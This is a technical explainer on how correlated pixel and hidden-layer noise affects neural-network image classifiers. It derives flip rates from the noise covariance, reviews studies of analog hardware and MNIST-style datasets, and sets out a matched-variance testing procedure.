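# How correlated noise harms image classifiers, and how to train against it

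## What correlated noise is and where it comes from

Image noise is random variation in pixel values that is unrelated to the scene. The simplest model gives each pixel an independent random error. In real instruments, however, errors at different places are often correlated. Interference leaves blotches, readout electronics leave stripes, and an unsteady power supply can disturb a whole array of components at once. Correlated noise can reduce the accuracy of a neural network that classifies images much more or much less than uncorrelated noise of the same strength, depending on how the noise lines up with the image patterns the network relies on.

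### Images, scores and additive noise

A computer stores a grayscale image as a list of d numbers, one per pixel. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. Researchers often divide the raw brightness values by 255 so that every number lies between 0 and 1, as in *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova, 2026). A classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per class (ten for the ten digits), and its answer is the class with the highest score.

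Additive noise is a list of d random numbers, added to the image pixel by pixel. It is usually Gaussian with mean zero, so it brightens a pixel as often as it darkens it, and its typical size is the standard deviation σ. On the 0-to-1 scale, σ = 0.1 looks like mild grain, while σ = 1.0 is the full difference between black and white. *Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast Digital Light Projector* (2026) describes a network whose accuracy on MNIST digits, at σ = 1.0, fell significantly and fluctuated more during training.

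### Variance, covariance and the matrix Σ

For noise with mean zero, the variance of a pixel, σ², is the average of its squared noise value. The covariance of two pixels is the average of the product of their noise values. It is positive when the two values tend to have the same sign, negative when they tend to have opposite signs, and zero when they are independent. Dividing the covariance by σ² gives the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. The covariance matrix Σ is a table with one row and one column for each pixel, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else.

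A two-pixel example shows why the off-diagonal cells matter. Suppose the noise in each pixel has σ = 0.1, so its variance is 0.01, and the covariance is 0.008, a correlation of 0.8. The rows of Σ are then (0.01, 0.008) and (0.008, 0.01). The variance of the sum of the two noise values is 0.01 + 0.01 + 2 × 0.008 = 0.036, and the variance of their difference is 0.01 + 0.01 − 2 × 0.008 = 0.004. With independent noise, both would be 0.020. The correlation therefore nearly doubles the noise variance for a classifier that relies on the total brightness of the two pixels, and cuts it to a fifth for one that relies on the contrast between them. Inspecting the pixels one at a time would not reveal the correlation, because each pixel's variance is still 0.01.

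The same bookkeeping extends to 784 pixels, where Σ has 784 rows and 784 columns. Three kinds of noise serve as landmarks:

- Independent noise, also called white or uncorrelated noise, has zeros everywhere off the diagonal.
- Smooth noise has correlations that fade with distance. A common model sets the correlation of two pixels at distance r to exp(−r/ℓ), where ℓ is the correlation length, the distance at which the correlation has dropped to about 0.37.
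- Common-offset noise adds one and the same random value to every pixel, so every cell of Σ equals σ².

The table compares them on a 28 × 28 image with σ = 0.1 at every pixel and, for the smooth noise, ℓ = 3 pixels.

| Noise | Correlation of adjacent pixels | Standard deviation of the image's mean brightness | Standard deviation of the difference between adjacent pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.004 | 0.141 |
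| Smooth, ℓ = 3 | 0.72 | 0.023 | 0.075 |
| Common-offset | 1 | 0.100 | 0 |

Averaging 784 independent errors shrinks them by a factor of 28, the square root of 784, because positive and negative errors mostly cancel, whereas averaging 784 copies of the same error doesn't reduce it. Subtracting one pixel from its neighbour removes any error they share but not their independent errors. Smooth noise lies between these two extremes, approaching independent noise as ℓ shrinks to zero and common-offset noise as ℓ grows far beyond the image width.

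The comparison is fair only because all three noises have the same variance at each pixel, which this report calls matched variance. *Distributional Consistency Loss* (2025) gives one recipe for smooth noise that meets this condition. It blurs independent Gaussian noise, which makes neighbouring values similar but also lowers their variance, because a blur is a local average. It then scales the result back up to the original standard deviation, so that only the correlation differs.

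### Coarse and fine noise

The same noise can also be described by its power spectrum, which is often easier to picture than a table of 614,656 cells. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from a uniform grey level through broad light and dark zones to stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next. Broad patterns have low spatial frequency and narrow ones have high spatial frequency. The power spectrum is the amount of the noise's variance at each frequency. At matched variance the total is fixed, so correlation can only move variance between frequencies.

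Independent noise has equal variance at all frequencies and is called "white" by analogy with white light. Smooth noise is low-frequency noise, and the two-pixel example shows why. The sum of two neighbours measures a coarse pattern, and their difference measures the finest pattern that two pixels can hold. Positive correlation between neighbours increases the variance of the sum and reduces the variance of the difference, which shifts variance from fine patterns to coarse ones. Common-offset noise is the extreme case, with all of its variance at frequency zero, the uniform grey level. Correlated noise is not always smooth, because noise whose neighbouring values tend to oppose each other has most of its variance at high frequencies.

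Natural images also have most of their content at low frequencies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) showed this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by averaging the spectra of small photographs. Smooth noise therefore overlaps with the image's spectrum much more than independent noise does.

### Physical sources

Holographic microscopes illuminate a sample with coherent light and record an interference pattern, from which software reconstructs an image. In *Hologram Noise Model for Data Augmentation and Deep Learning*, Terbe, Orzó and colleagues (2024) measured correlated noise in holograms of water samples. The noise was a mottled background, probably caused by light scattering from particles smaller than a micrometre or from dirt on the sample cell. In 70 noisy backgrounds of 256 × 256 pixels, the values at single pixels followed a Gaussian distribution.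 The correlation between pixels fell equally in all directions and was close to zero at about 10 pixels. An exponential curve fitted the decline well, and the team later used it to generate noise for training a classifier.

Noise can be more strongly correlated in some directions than in others. The readout electronics of infrared detectors leave horizontal bands, and *Correlated Read Noise Reduction in Infrared Arrays Using Deep Learning* (2022) shows that such structures remain visible after existing correction methods. Pixels along a band share much of their noise with each other but may share little with pixels a short way above or below. Σ can still describe this noise, but a single correlation length describes it poorly.

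Common-offset noise occurs mainly in analog neural networks, which compute with voltages, currents or light instead of binary digits. This can save a great deal of energy but exposes every operation to physical disturbance. Semenova, Porte and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks*, pointed out that a few central factors, such as a circuit's supply voltage or temperature, affect large parts of it in a similar way. In the optical network they studied, the camera contributed mostly independent noise, while the laser and, more strongly, the light modulator disturbed all neurons at once. Both of these shared disturbances were multiplicative, meaning that they scaled every signal by a common factor, whereas common-offset noise adds the same amount to each signal regardless of its strength. Duque, Freire and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Analog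 Neural Network Robustness*, used the additive version, with one random value shared by all neurons in a layer, and named temperature, supply voltages and lasers as typical causes.

A shared cause can affect neurons differently. In *Beyond Noise*, Summ, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a heat gun to warm an analog chip called BrainScaleS-2 from about 40 °C to about 90 °C and compared its arithmetic with exact results. As the chip warmed, the mean errors of its neurons shifted by different amounts and in different directions. These systematic shifts caused most of the loss in signal quality, and random noise caused only a small part. As a rough model, suppose a random temperature change T shifts the error of neuron i by gᵢT. The covariance of the errors of neurons i and j is then gᵢgⱼ times the variance of T, so it is negative when the two neurons drift in opposite directions. Common-offset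 noise is the special case in which all the gᵢ are equal. Judging by this one chip, it is an idealisation, useful mainly because it is the simplest extreme.

### Noise on the pixels and noise inside the network

The analog studies differ from the imaging studies in where the noise enters. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds them up, and passes the total through an activation function, often an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. The layers between the input and the final scores are called hidden layers. Pixel noise corrupts the image before it reaches the first layer, whereas hidden-layer noise corrupts the activations and leaves the image clean. Duque and colleagues, for example, fed clean 784-pixel images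 into a network with two hidden layers of 300 neurons each and added noise only after the activation functions.

Some results apply to both input noise and noise inside the network, because each neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of noise values whether they come from pixels or from other neurons. Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021) observed in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks* that their theory of internal noise also covers noisy input data if one assigns the noise to the first layer.

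The analogy has limits. The same paper reports that nonlinear activation functions partly break up correlations between neurons, so an offset that all pixels share does not stay a shared offset deeper in the network. The effect of noise also depends on the layer. When Maksimov and colleagues added independent noise to one layer at a time in a network with three hidden layers, noise in the first did more damage than noise in the last. The neurons of a fully connected layer also have no spatial order. Their noise has a covariance matrix but no correlation length in pixels and no spatial power spectrum, so an experiment on hidden layers cannot show what smooth noise does to an image.

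### MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST

Most of the relevant experiments use three datasets, each with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. All the images are 28 × 28 pixels and grayscale. MNIST, released in 1998, contains the digits 0 to 9. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) replaced the digits with shirts, trousers, shoes, bags and other products from the retailer Zalando's catalogue. *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2018) introduced KMNIST, which contains cursive Japanese characters from 35 eighteenth-century books. KMNIST is harder than MNIST partly because one character can have several quite different written forms. A small convolutional network (a type that scans the image with local filters) reached 99.06% accuracy on MNIST and 95.12% on KMNIST.

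Researchers like these datasets because they are small and every major machine-learning library supplies them, so an idea takes minutes to try. The small d also helps with work on correlated noise, because a full covariance matrix for MNIST fits easily in memory, whereas one for a 224 × 224 colour photograph would have more than 22 billion entries.

The drawback is that the tasks are easy. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a wide range of convolutional networks now have error rates below 0.5% on MNIST. Xiao and colleagues found that even a linear classifier, which only weighs and adds pixel values, reached 92.9% on MNIST and 83.9% on Fashion-MNIST. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026), Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues trained networks on all three datasets after replacing 80% of the pixels,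 each chosen independently, with random values. The networks still classified roughly 70% or more of the clean test images correctly. Under very heavy corruption, they behaved much like a rule that assigns each image to the class whose average training image it most resembles. That rule suits centred objects on plain backgrounds but would do poorly on photographs, where a dog may stand anywhere in the frame and face either way.

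Sensitivity to coarse (low-frequency) and fine (high-frequency) noise also differs between datasets. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, with a network for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both kinds of noise, while the SVHN network was sensitive only to low-frequency noise. A result about smooth noise on MNIST is therefore weak evidence about photographs until the experiment is repeated on them.

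### When correlation makes noise worse

Published findings conflict on whether correlated noise does more harm than other noise. In the 2019 study, Semenova and colleagues simulated a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each and found that shared noise degraded the output much more than independent noise did. Yin and colleagues held the total size of the noise fixed and varied its frequency. They found that ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers withstood noise at the very lowest frequencies best, although that noise is the most strongly correlated between neighbouring pixels.

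The two results are compatible. Every connection in the simulated network had the same positive weight, so each neuron computed an average, and averaging preserves a shared error but suppresses independent ones. A trained image classifier has both positive and negative weights and can respond to contrasts between inputs, where a shared error largely cancels. The strength of the correlation alone therefore does not determine whether correlated noise is more harmful than independent noise. For a given classifier, with the variance at each pixel held fixed, the question is which covariance matrices raise the error rate above its level under independent noise, and by how much.

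## Predicting the damage from the noise covariance

One formula gives the exact answer to this question for a classifier whose scores are weighted sums of pixel values. For a neural network, the formula is a good approximation when the noise is small enough that the scores change almost in proportion to it.

### The flip rate of a linear score

For a clean image x that the classifier labels correctly, let w be the weights of the correct class minus those of its nearest rival, with one entry per pixel. The difference between the two classes' scores is the margin m = wᵀx + b, where wᵀx is the sum of the products wⱼxⱼ and b is a constant. Adding noise n to the image changes this difference by wᵀn. This change is a weighted sum of Gaussian noise values, so it is also Gaussian, with mean zero.

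The variance of this change is the average of (wᵀn)². Multiplying out the square gives one term wᵢwⱼnᵢnⱼ for every pair of pixels, and the average of nᵢnⱼ is by definition the cell Σᵢⱼ of the covariance matrix. The variance is therefore the sum of wᵢwⱼΣᵢⱼ over all pairs, which matrix notation shortens to wᵀΣw. The label flips to the rival when the noise lowers the difference by more than m. This happens with probability

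Φ(−m / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z.

The flip rate depends only on the ratio of the margin to the standard deviation of the score noise. It is 16% when the margin equals the standard deviation, 2.3% when it is twice the standard deviation and 0.13% when it is three times. The flip rate never exceeds 50%, because noise with mean zero raises the margin as often as it lowers it.

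With ten classes, there are nine rival classes, each with its own w and margin. The chance of a wrong label is at least the largest of the nine flip rates and at most their sum. Averaging over the images predicts the accuracy on a whole test set. Under mild noise, the few images with small margins account for most of the drop in accuracy.

### Independent noise against a common offset

The two extreme covariance matrices show how a shared error changes the variance of the score noise. Under independent noise, only the diagonal cells contribute, and the variance is σ²∑wⱼ² (∑ is a sum over pixels, and Σ is still the covariance matrix). Under common-offset noise, every cell equals σ², and the double sum simplifies to σ²(∑wⱼ)². Positive and negative weights can cancel in the second expression but not in the first.

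Let μ be the mean weight and η the mean squared weight. Independent noise then gives a variance of σ²dη and a common offset gives σ²d²μ², so the common offset is worse when dμ² > η. Semenova and Brunner (2022), in *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks*, derived this criterion for noisy neurons, with the number of inputs to a neuron in place of the number of pixels. The variance from a common offset is dμ²/η times the variance from independent noise. This ratio ranges from 0, when the weights sum to zero, to d, when all weights are equal.

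Suppose a classifier for 28 × 28 images has weights with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.05, the noise has σ = 0.2 at every pixel, and the margin is 1. The mean squared weight is 0.01² + 0.05² = 0.0026. Independent noise therefore gives the score a variance of 0.04 × 784 × 0.0026 ≈ 0.082 and a standard deviation of 0.29, for a flip rate of Φ(−3.50), about 0.02%. A common offset shifts every pixel by the same amount, so its effect depends on the sum of the weights, which is 7.84. It gives the score a standard deviation of 0.2 × 7.84 ≈ 1.57, for a flip rate of Φ(−0.64), about 26%.

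| Noise, σ = 0.2 | Score noise, mean weight 0.01 | Flip rate | Score noise, mean weight 0 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.29 | 0.02% | 0.28 | 0.02% |
| Smooth, ℓ = 3 | 0.46 | 1.4% | 0.27 | 0.01% |
| Common-offset | 1.57 | 26% | 0 | 0% |

The row for smooth noise uses the exponential correlation model and assumes that large and small weights are scattered randomly over the image. When the mean weight is zero, the common offset does not change a linear score, because its effects through the positive and negative weights cancel.

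A very small mean weight is enough to make common-offset noise more harmful than independent noise. In this example the two do equal harm at a mean weight of about 0.0018, less than 4% of the spread of the weights. Such a small mean matters because the offset adds it up over 784 pixels, while the random variations in the weights largely cancel.

At matched variance, some noise can do more damage than the common offset. The worst noise moves every pixel by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, so that nothing cancels. Its score variance is σ²(∑|wⱼ|)². If the weights in the example follow a Gaussian distribution, the score noise reaches about 6.4 and the flip rate 44%. A physical source is unlikely to match the signs of a trained classifier's weights so closely unless all the weights are positive, in which case the worst noise is the common offset.

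### Noise strength and distance to the boundary

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, expressed the same dependence geometrically. They compared an image's distance to the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes have equal scores, with the factor by which the noise must be scaled up before it changes the label with probability ε. The distance is the length of the smallest change that an adversary could make to alter the label. For a linear score it equals m/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ = √(∑wⱼ²) is the length of w. The noise is normalized so that the pixel variances sum to 1 before any scaling.

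Their Theorem 2 bounds the ratio of the noise scale to the distance. For any ε below 1/3, the ratio lies between

ζ₁ · ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖ and ζ₂ · ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖,

with ζ₁ = 1/√(2 ln(1/ε)) and ζ₂ = 1/√(1 − √(3ε)). The matrix √Σ is the one whose square is Σ, so ‖√Σ w‖ is just √(wᵀΣw), the standard deviation of the score noise. The proof writes correlated noise as √Σ times independent noise, which turns the problem into one about a single Gaussian variable. An upper bound on its tail then gives ζ₁, and a lower bound gives ζ₂. The bounds are loose for a linear score, since inverting the flip-rate formula gives the constant exactly. At ε = 1% it is 0.43, while the theorem allows anything from 0.33 to 1.10.

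The factor ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖ measures how much safer random noise is than an adversary. For independent noise it equals √d, or 28 on MNIST images. The noise has to be about 28 times as long as the shortest harmful change, up to the constant, because nearly all of its length lies in directions that don't affect the score. For common-offset noise and the weights of the worked example, the factor drops to 5.1. If all weights are equal, it drops to 1 because the random offset points along the shortest route to the boundary.

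The eigenvectors of Σ help show which noises lower the factor. They are d patterns u₁, …, u_d whose amplitudes in the noise are uncorrelated, and pattern i has variance λᵢ². With w scaled to length 1, wᵀΣw is the sum of λᵢ²(uᵢᵀw)², so each pattern does damage in proportion to its variance times its squared overlap with the weights. A weight vector pointing in a random direction has an average squared overlap of 1/d with every pattern. Since the λᵢ² sum to 1, the average of wᵀΣw is 1/d for any Σ. Franceschi and colleagues concluded that for typical weights the factor is of order √d, whether or not the noise is correlated.

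This result is an average, and individual directions can differ widely from it when a few patterns hold most of the noise. Common-offset noise has only one pattern, and its overlap with a random direction varies greatly. It produces less score variance than independent noise for about 68% of random directions and more for the other 32%. Average error can also differ when average variance is equal. With the weight length, noise and margin of the worked example, the flip rate averaged over random directions is about 0.55% for the common offset and still 0.02% for independent noise, because the directions with more variance add far more errors than those with less can remove.

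Trained weights are not random either. Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise to only the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet photographs and tested VGG-19, a large convolutional network, on them. Their theory, which assumes random directions, predicted a ratio between ½√d and 2√d at ε = 15%. Most results roughly agreed, but images with many white pixels could exceed the upper limit. The team suggested that white pixels often belong to the background and so are related to the network's decisions. The noise was independent from pixel to pixel, with unequal variances, so the experiment supports the theory's treatment of unequal variances but does not test correlation.

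The theorem also extends to nonlinear scores if the decision boundary is "locally approximately flat". This means that, within some distance of the image, the boundary stays between two parallel planes, one slightly nearer to the image than the closest boundary point and the other slightly farther away. Theorem 4 then gives the same factor, with w replaced by the gradient of the score difference at that closest point, and somewhat wider constants. Networks seem to meet the condition at least in part, since cross-sections of the boundary of CaffeNet, another ImageNet classifier, show little curvature along random directions.

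### The overlap of two spectra

Many imaging noises have the same statistics everywhere in the image, so that the covariance of two pixels depends only on the displacement between them. The eigenvectors of Σ are then, apart from effects at the borders, the wave patterns of the power spectrum. In this case

wᵀΣw = (1/d) ∑ₖ P(k) · |ŵ(k)|².

The sum runs over the d spatial frequencies k. P(k) is the power of the noise at frequency k, scaled so that its average is σ². The other factor, |ŵ(k)|², is the squared magnitude of the Fourier transform of the weights. It measures how strongly the score responds to a wave of that frequency and may be called the classifier's sensitivity spectrum.

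The formula gives the correct result in both extreme cases. Independent noise has P(k) = σ² at all frequencies, and ∑|ŵ(k)|²/d equals ∑wⱼ², so the formula again gives σ²∑wⱼ². The common offset has power dσ² at frequency zero and none elsewhere. The transform of the weights at frequency zero is their sum, so the formula gives σ²(∑wⱼ)².

At matched variance the average of P(k) is fixed, so correlated noise is worse than independent noise exactly when its power tends to be above average at the frequencies where the sensitivity is above average. Whether smooth noise is better or worse than independent noise therefore depends on the sensitivity. In the two-pixel example, the difference of the neighbours has a sensitivity of 4 sin²(πk), with k in cycles per pixel along the line joining them. This is zero for uniform grey and reaches 4 for the finest stripes. The sum of the neighbours has a sensitivity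 of 4 cos²(πk), which is highest for uniform grey.

The worked example lies between these cases. Its scattered weights have a sensitivity of about 2 at most frequencies but 61.5 at frequency zero, because the mean weight is not zero. Noise with a correlation length of 3 pixels has a power of about 42σ² at frequency zero, between σ² for independent noise and 784σ² for the common offset, so its flip rate of 1.4% also falls between theirs. If neighbouring pixels had similar weights, as in a classifier that detects broad strokes, the sensitivity would be high over a range of low frequencies and the smooth noise would do more harm.

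This also explains why Yin and colleagues' photograph classifiers best withstood noise at the very lowest frequencies, where their sensitivity must have been low. One can measure a network's sensitivity spectrum directly by adding one wave pattern at a time, which produces a chart called a Fourier heat map. Someone who knows both spectra can also change the classifier or filter the image to reduce the overlap.

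### Simulations of noisy analog networks

Research on analog hardware tests the difference between ∑wⱼ² and (∑wⱼ)² most directly. These studies usually use the signal-to-noise ratio, which is an output's mean divided by its standard deviation, both taken over many repetitions of the same input.

In the equal-weight network that Semenova and colleagues simulated in 2019, every connection from a hidden layer had the weight 1/200. A neuron with such inputs has (∑wⱼ)² = 1 and ∑wⱼ² = 1/200, so it passes on common noise at full strength but divides the variance of independent noise by 200. The damage was limited overall, and a single noisy neuron had less than twice the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole network. The network was most vulnerable at its input and output, which had one neuron each. Noise in the input neuron reached every later neuron and so became common noise. Noise in the output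 neuron could not be averaged out because no layer followed it.

When the weights are unequal, the effects of independent and common noise can vary separately. Semenova and Brunner connected 100 noisy neurons to one noiseless output through two different sets of weights. Both sets had a dμ² of about 0.010, but η was 0.0014 for the first and 0.034 for the second. Consistent with the formulas, the second set let through much more independent noise, while the effect of common noise was almost unchanged. The criterion only compares the two kinds of noise, so both can be large even when it is met.

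Networks with nearly the same accuracy can have very different weight sums after training. Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks*, trained two small convolutional networks on MNIST that reached 92.32% and 92.11% test accuracy. In both, 3,380 convolutional neurons fed ten outputs, one per digit. When the researchers added common noise of the same strength to those neurons, the output variances of the two networks differed by orders of magnitude. The table gives the outputs with the highest and lowest ratios in each network.

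| Output | (∑wⱼ)², for common noise | ∑wⱼ², for independent noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, digit 6 | 1,010,896 | 6,232 | 162 |
| Network 1, digit 3 | 8,309 | 5,137 | 1.6 |
| Network 2, digit 6 | 258,406 | 6,036 | 43 |
| Network 2, digit 1 | 791 | 6,283 | 0.13 |

Judged by variance, common noise was more harmful than independent noise at all ten outputs of the first network, but less harmful at three outputs of the second (those for 0, 1 and 4). The sums of squared weights were nearly the same in both networks, so a test with independent noise would not have shown this difference.

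The second network also shows why the criterion should use the weights into one output at a time. Some of its outputs have a positive mean weight and others a negative one, so they partly cancel, and the mean over the whole matrix is only −0.023. That mean predicts a value of about 6,000 for (∑wⱼ)², but the true average over the ten outputs is nearly 74,000. Semenova and Brunner stated their criterion with averages over the whole matrix, and Kolesnikov and Semenova recommended separate averages when the outputs differ this much.

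A large variance at an output need not cause errors, because the predicted label depends on the differences between outputs. In the first network, the weights into the outputs for 0 and 8 sum to about 502 and 485, so common noise moves both scores a long way but by almost the same amount. The value of (∑wⱼ)² is roughly 250,000 and 235,000 for the two separate outputs, but only about 300 for their difference. Predicting misclassification therefore requires applying the formula to the difference between two rows of weights, as in the derivation above. Similarly, common multiplicative noise is harmless at a final linear layer without constant terms, because it scales all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged as long as that factor is positive.

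### What pooling removes

Averaging can reduce random errors, and networks already do it in mean-pooling layers, which replace a group of neighbouring neurons with their average. Semenova and Brunner calculated the effect for m neurons that receive the same input (here m is the size of the group, not the margin). Averaging divides the variance of independent noise by m, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √m, but it leaves common noise unchanged.

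Kolesnikov and Semenova found both effects in convolutional networks with groups of 2 × 2 neurons. Mean pooling strongly reduced independent noise, and their formula for common noise remained accurate without any correction for the pooling layer. Yet the output variance from common noise was often much lower in networks with pooling than in those without, because training with a pooling layer produced weights with smaller sums. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each group, had a similar indirect effect on additive common noise. It also passes on a shared offset unchanged, because adding the same number to every value in a group adds that number to their maximum.

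A separate experiment by Semenova and Brunner shows how much accuracy can depend on the weight sums. Their MNIST network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and reached 97.54% accuracy without noise. Adding independent noise and common noise ten times as intense reduced accuracy to 92.97%. To counter the noise, they combined pooling with a "ghost neuron", an extra neuron that receives no input but carries the same common noise as the rest of its layer, so the network can subtract that noise.

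One ghost neuron in the last layer, subtracted equally from all ten outputs, improved the signal-to-noise ratio fourfold but raised accuracy only to 93.1%, probably because an equal subtraction does not change which output is largest. The team then gave each neuron in every layer its own ghost weight, equal to minus the sum of its other incoming weights. Cancelling the sums in this way recovered almost all the lost accuracy, bringing it to 97.49%, although the signal-to-noise ratio stayed in the same range. The common noise was much stronger than the independent noise here, so this result does not compare the two at matched variance.

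### From hidden layers to pixels

All these simulations put the noise inside the network. The same formulas hold for noisy pixels entering the first layer, but the effects differ. If all pixels share one offset, each first-layer neuron receives that offset multiplied by the sum of its own weights, so neurons with positive sums and neurons with negative sums err in opposite directions even before the activation function. Even if the pixel noise is independent, two neurons with weights w_a and w_b still receive errors with covariance σ²w_aᵀw_b, which is zero only if the two weight vectors are at right angles.

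If the weights into every first-layer neuron sum to zero, adding the same offset to every pixel doesn't change the first layer's output, so it can't affect later layers, however nonlinear they are. A training penalty on these sums can push them towards zero.

In general, one replaces w by the input gradient g of the score difference, which standard software computes for each image. The variance is then approximately gᵀΣg. If recordings of the noise are available, one can estimate this without writing down Σ by multiplying each recorded noise image by g pixel by pixel, summing the products, and averaging the squares of these sums over the recordings. The common offset is simpler to test. The sum of the entries of g is the rate at which the score difference changes as the whole image brightens uniformly, so one can estimate it by adding the same small amount to every pixel and recomputing the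 scores.

### Where the linear picture fails

The linear formula uses the gradient at the clean image, but large noise moves the image to places where the gradient is different. Saturating units are the clearest case. The standard S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) has a slope of only 0.0025 at a = 6. If the noise in a has a standard deviation of 4, the formula predicts an output error of about 0.01. But the noise pushes a below zero 6.7% of the time, and the output then drops from nearly 1 to less than 0.5. At a = 0, the formula overestimates the error. The slope there is 0.25, so the formula predicts an output standard deviation of 1, but a variable between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5.

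Semenova and colleagues observed this breakdown in their 2021 simulations of networks with up to 12 layers and equal weights. When the activation function had a maximum slope of 1, the linear approximation matched the simulated noise, and the noise did not build up from layer to layer. At a maximum slope of 1.5, the noise grew with depth before levelling off, and the approximation became less accurate in the deeper layers. Adding higher-order terms mostly reduced the error. The linear approximation still agreed well with simulations of two trained classifiers, one for MNIST and one for Fashion-MNIST, under low-intensity additive noise. In a trained network, noise can still accumulate when the slope is below 1, because their formula for trained networks also multiplies the noise from earlier layers by the sum of squared weights.

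If the score difference is curved, the noise shifts the margin as well as spreading it out, because it adds a quadratic term whose average is not zero. The average shift is half the trace of HΣ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, so it also depends on how the noise lines up with the network. Even when the gradient sums to zero, so that a common offset has no first-order effect, the offset can still change the score through the quadratic term.

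Franceschi and colleagues' guarantee is also weakest for strongly correlated noise. Theorem 4 requires the boundary to stay nearly flat out to a distance that contains the multiplier 1 + 8 Tr(Σ²) ln(4/ε), where Tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances λᵢ⁴ of the noise patterns. On MNIST-sized images at ε = 1%, this multiplier is 1.06 for independent noise and about 49 for a common offset. This condition is sufficient but may be far from necessary. However, the evidence that boundaries are flat comes from random directions, and a boundary that is flat along most of those can still be curved along a specific one, such as a uniform change in brightness or a broad smooth blotch.

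The formula is inaccurate even for a linear classifier if software clips noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1. On the black background of an MNIST digit, clipping removes the negative noise values and keeps the positive ones. The noise then has a positive mean and a smaller variance, and both depend on the image. The flip rate must therefore be calculated with the Σ of the clipped noise and a margin adjusted for the noise's mean.

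## Measuring the accuracy loss fairly

The flip-rate formula is only approximate for a neural network, so anyone who relies on it should also add noise to test images and count the errors. The test is simple, but small differences in how one scales or clips two kinds of noise can change which looks more harmful.

### The test procedure

A comparison at matched variance takes six steps:

1. For each test image, draw one independent Gaussian number per pixel, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
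2. Correlate these numbers, either by blurring them as if they were an image or by multiplying the list by a square root of Σ (any matrix L for which LLᵀ = Σ).
3. Multiply all the noise images by one constant that gives each pixel the intended variance σ².
4. Add the noise to the clean images.
5. Clip the results to the range from 0 to 1 if the camera or software in actual use does so.
6. Record the accuracy, and repeat for a grid of values of σ and of the correlation length ℓ, with several noise draws and several networks trained from different random seeds.

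The matrix method in step 2 works for any Σ, and for MNIST a standard library finds L almost instantly. Blurring is easier but gives a slightly different kind of smooth noise. After a Gaussian blur of width τ pixels, the correlation of two pixels at distance r is exp(−r²/4τ²), which drops to 0.37 at r = 2τ. *Distributional Consistency Loss* used blurs from τ = 0 to τ = 2.5 in its denoising tests, so its correlation lengths ran from 0 to 5 pixels. Step 3 is essential here because a blur with τ = 1.5 leaves only 3.5% of the original variance, and the smooth noise would seem harmless simply because it was so weak. Multiplying the noise by about 3.5τ, or 5.3 for this blur, restores the variance.

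For larger images, generating correlated noise with a Fourier transform is faster than using a matrix. Vashistha, Sarkar and Farahi (2026), in *Nonparametric Deconvolution and Denoising using Simulation Based Inference*, multiplied the transform of independent noise by the square root of the desired power spectrum and transformed the result back. In their model, the correlation between two pixels is ρ raised to the power of the number of rows plus the number of columns separating them, so ρ = 0.72 corresponds to ℓ = 3 along a row. Noise made this way wraps around, so pixels on the left edge are correlated with pixels on the right edge. Generating a larger noise image and cropping it avoids this. Cropping also helps with blurred noise, which otherwise tends to have the wrong variance near the border.

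Each test image needs its own noise draw. If all test images shared the same offset, the experiment would measure the effect of a single change in brightness, and repeating it with another offset could give a very different result. With fresh noise for each of 10,000 images, an accuracy near 90% has a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points. Differences between networks can be much larger, as with Kolesnikov and Semenova's two networks, so a result from one training run may not hold for the next.

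Comparing two noises at a single value of σ can also mislead, because the one that causes more errors at a low σ may cause fewer at a higher one. In the earlier example with randomly oriented weights and σ = 0.2, a common offset caused far more errors on average than independent noise. At σ of about 0.7, independent noise gives the score a standard deviation equal to the margin and flips 16% of the labels, while the common offset flips only about 10%. The offset strongly affects only a few classifiers. Their errors are enough to make its average the higher one when noise is weak, but when noise is strong, the many classifiers it hardly affects keep its average lower.

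### Variance per pixel or norm per image

Step 3 uses the same constant for all noise images. A common alternative is to scale each noise image separately so that all of them have the same norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values). The choice hardly matters for independent noise on MNIST-sized images, because averaging over 784 independent values keeps the variation in the squared norm to about 5% from image to image. The squared norm varies by about 18% for smooth noise with ℓ = 3 and by 141% for a common offset, whose strength depends on a single random number.

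Fixing the norm therefore gives every image a common offset of either +σ or −σ, rather than a Gaussian value that is usually small and occasionally large. The table shows the consequences for the earlier example, in which the common offset gives the score a standard deviation of 1.57.

| Scaling of the common offset | Flip rate, margin 1 | Flip rate, margin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance σ² at each pixel, Gaussian offset | 26% | 10% |
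| Same norm for every noise image, offset +σ or −σ | 50% | 0% |

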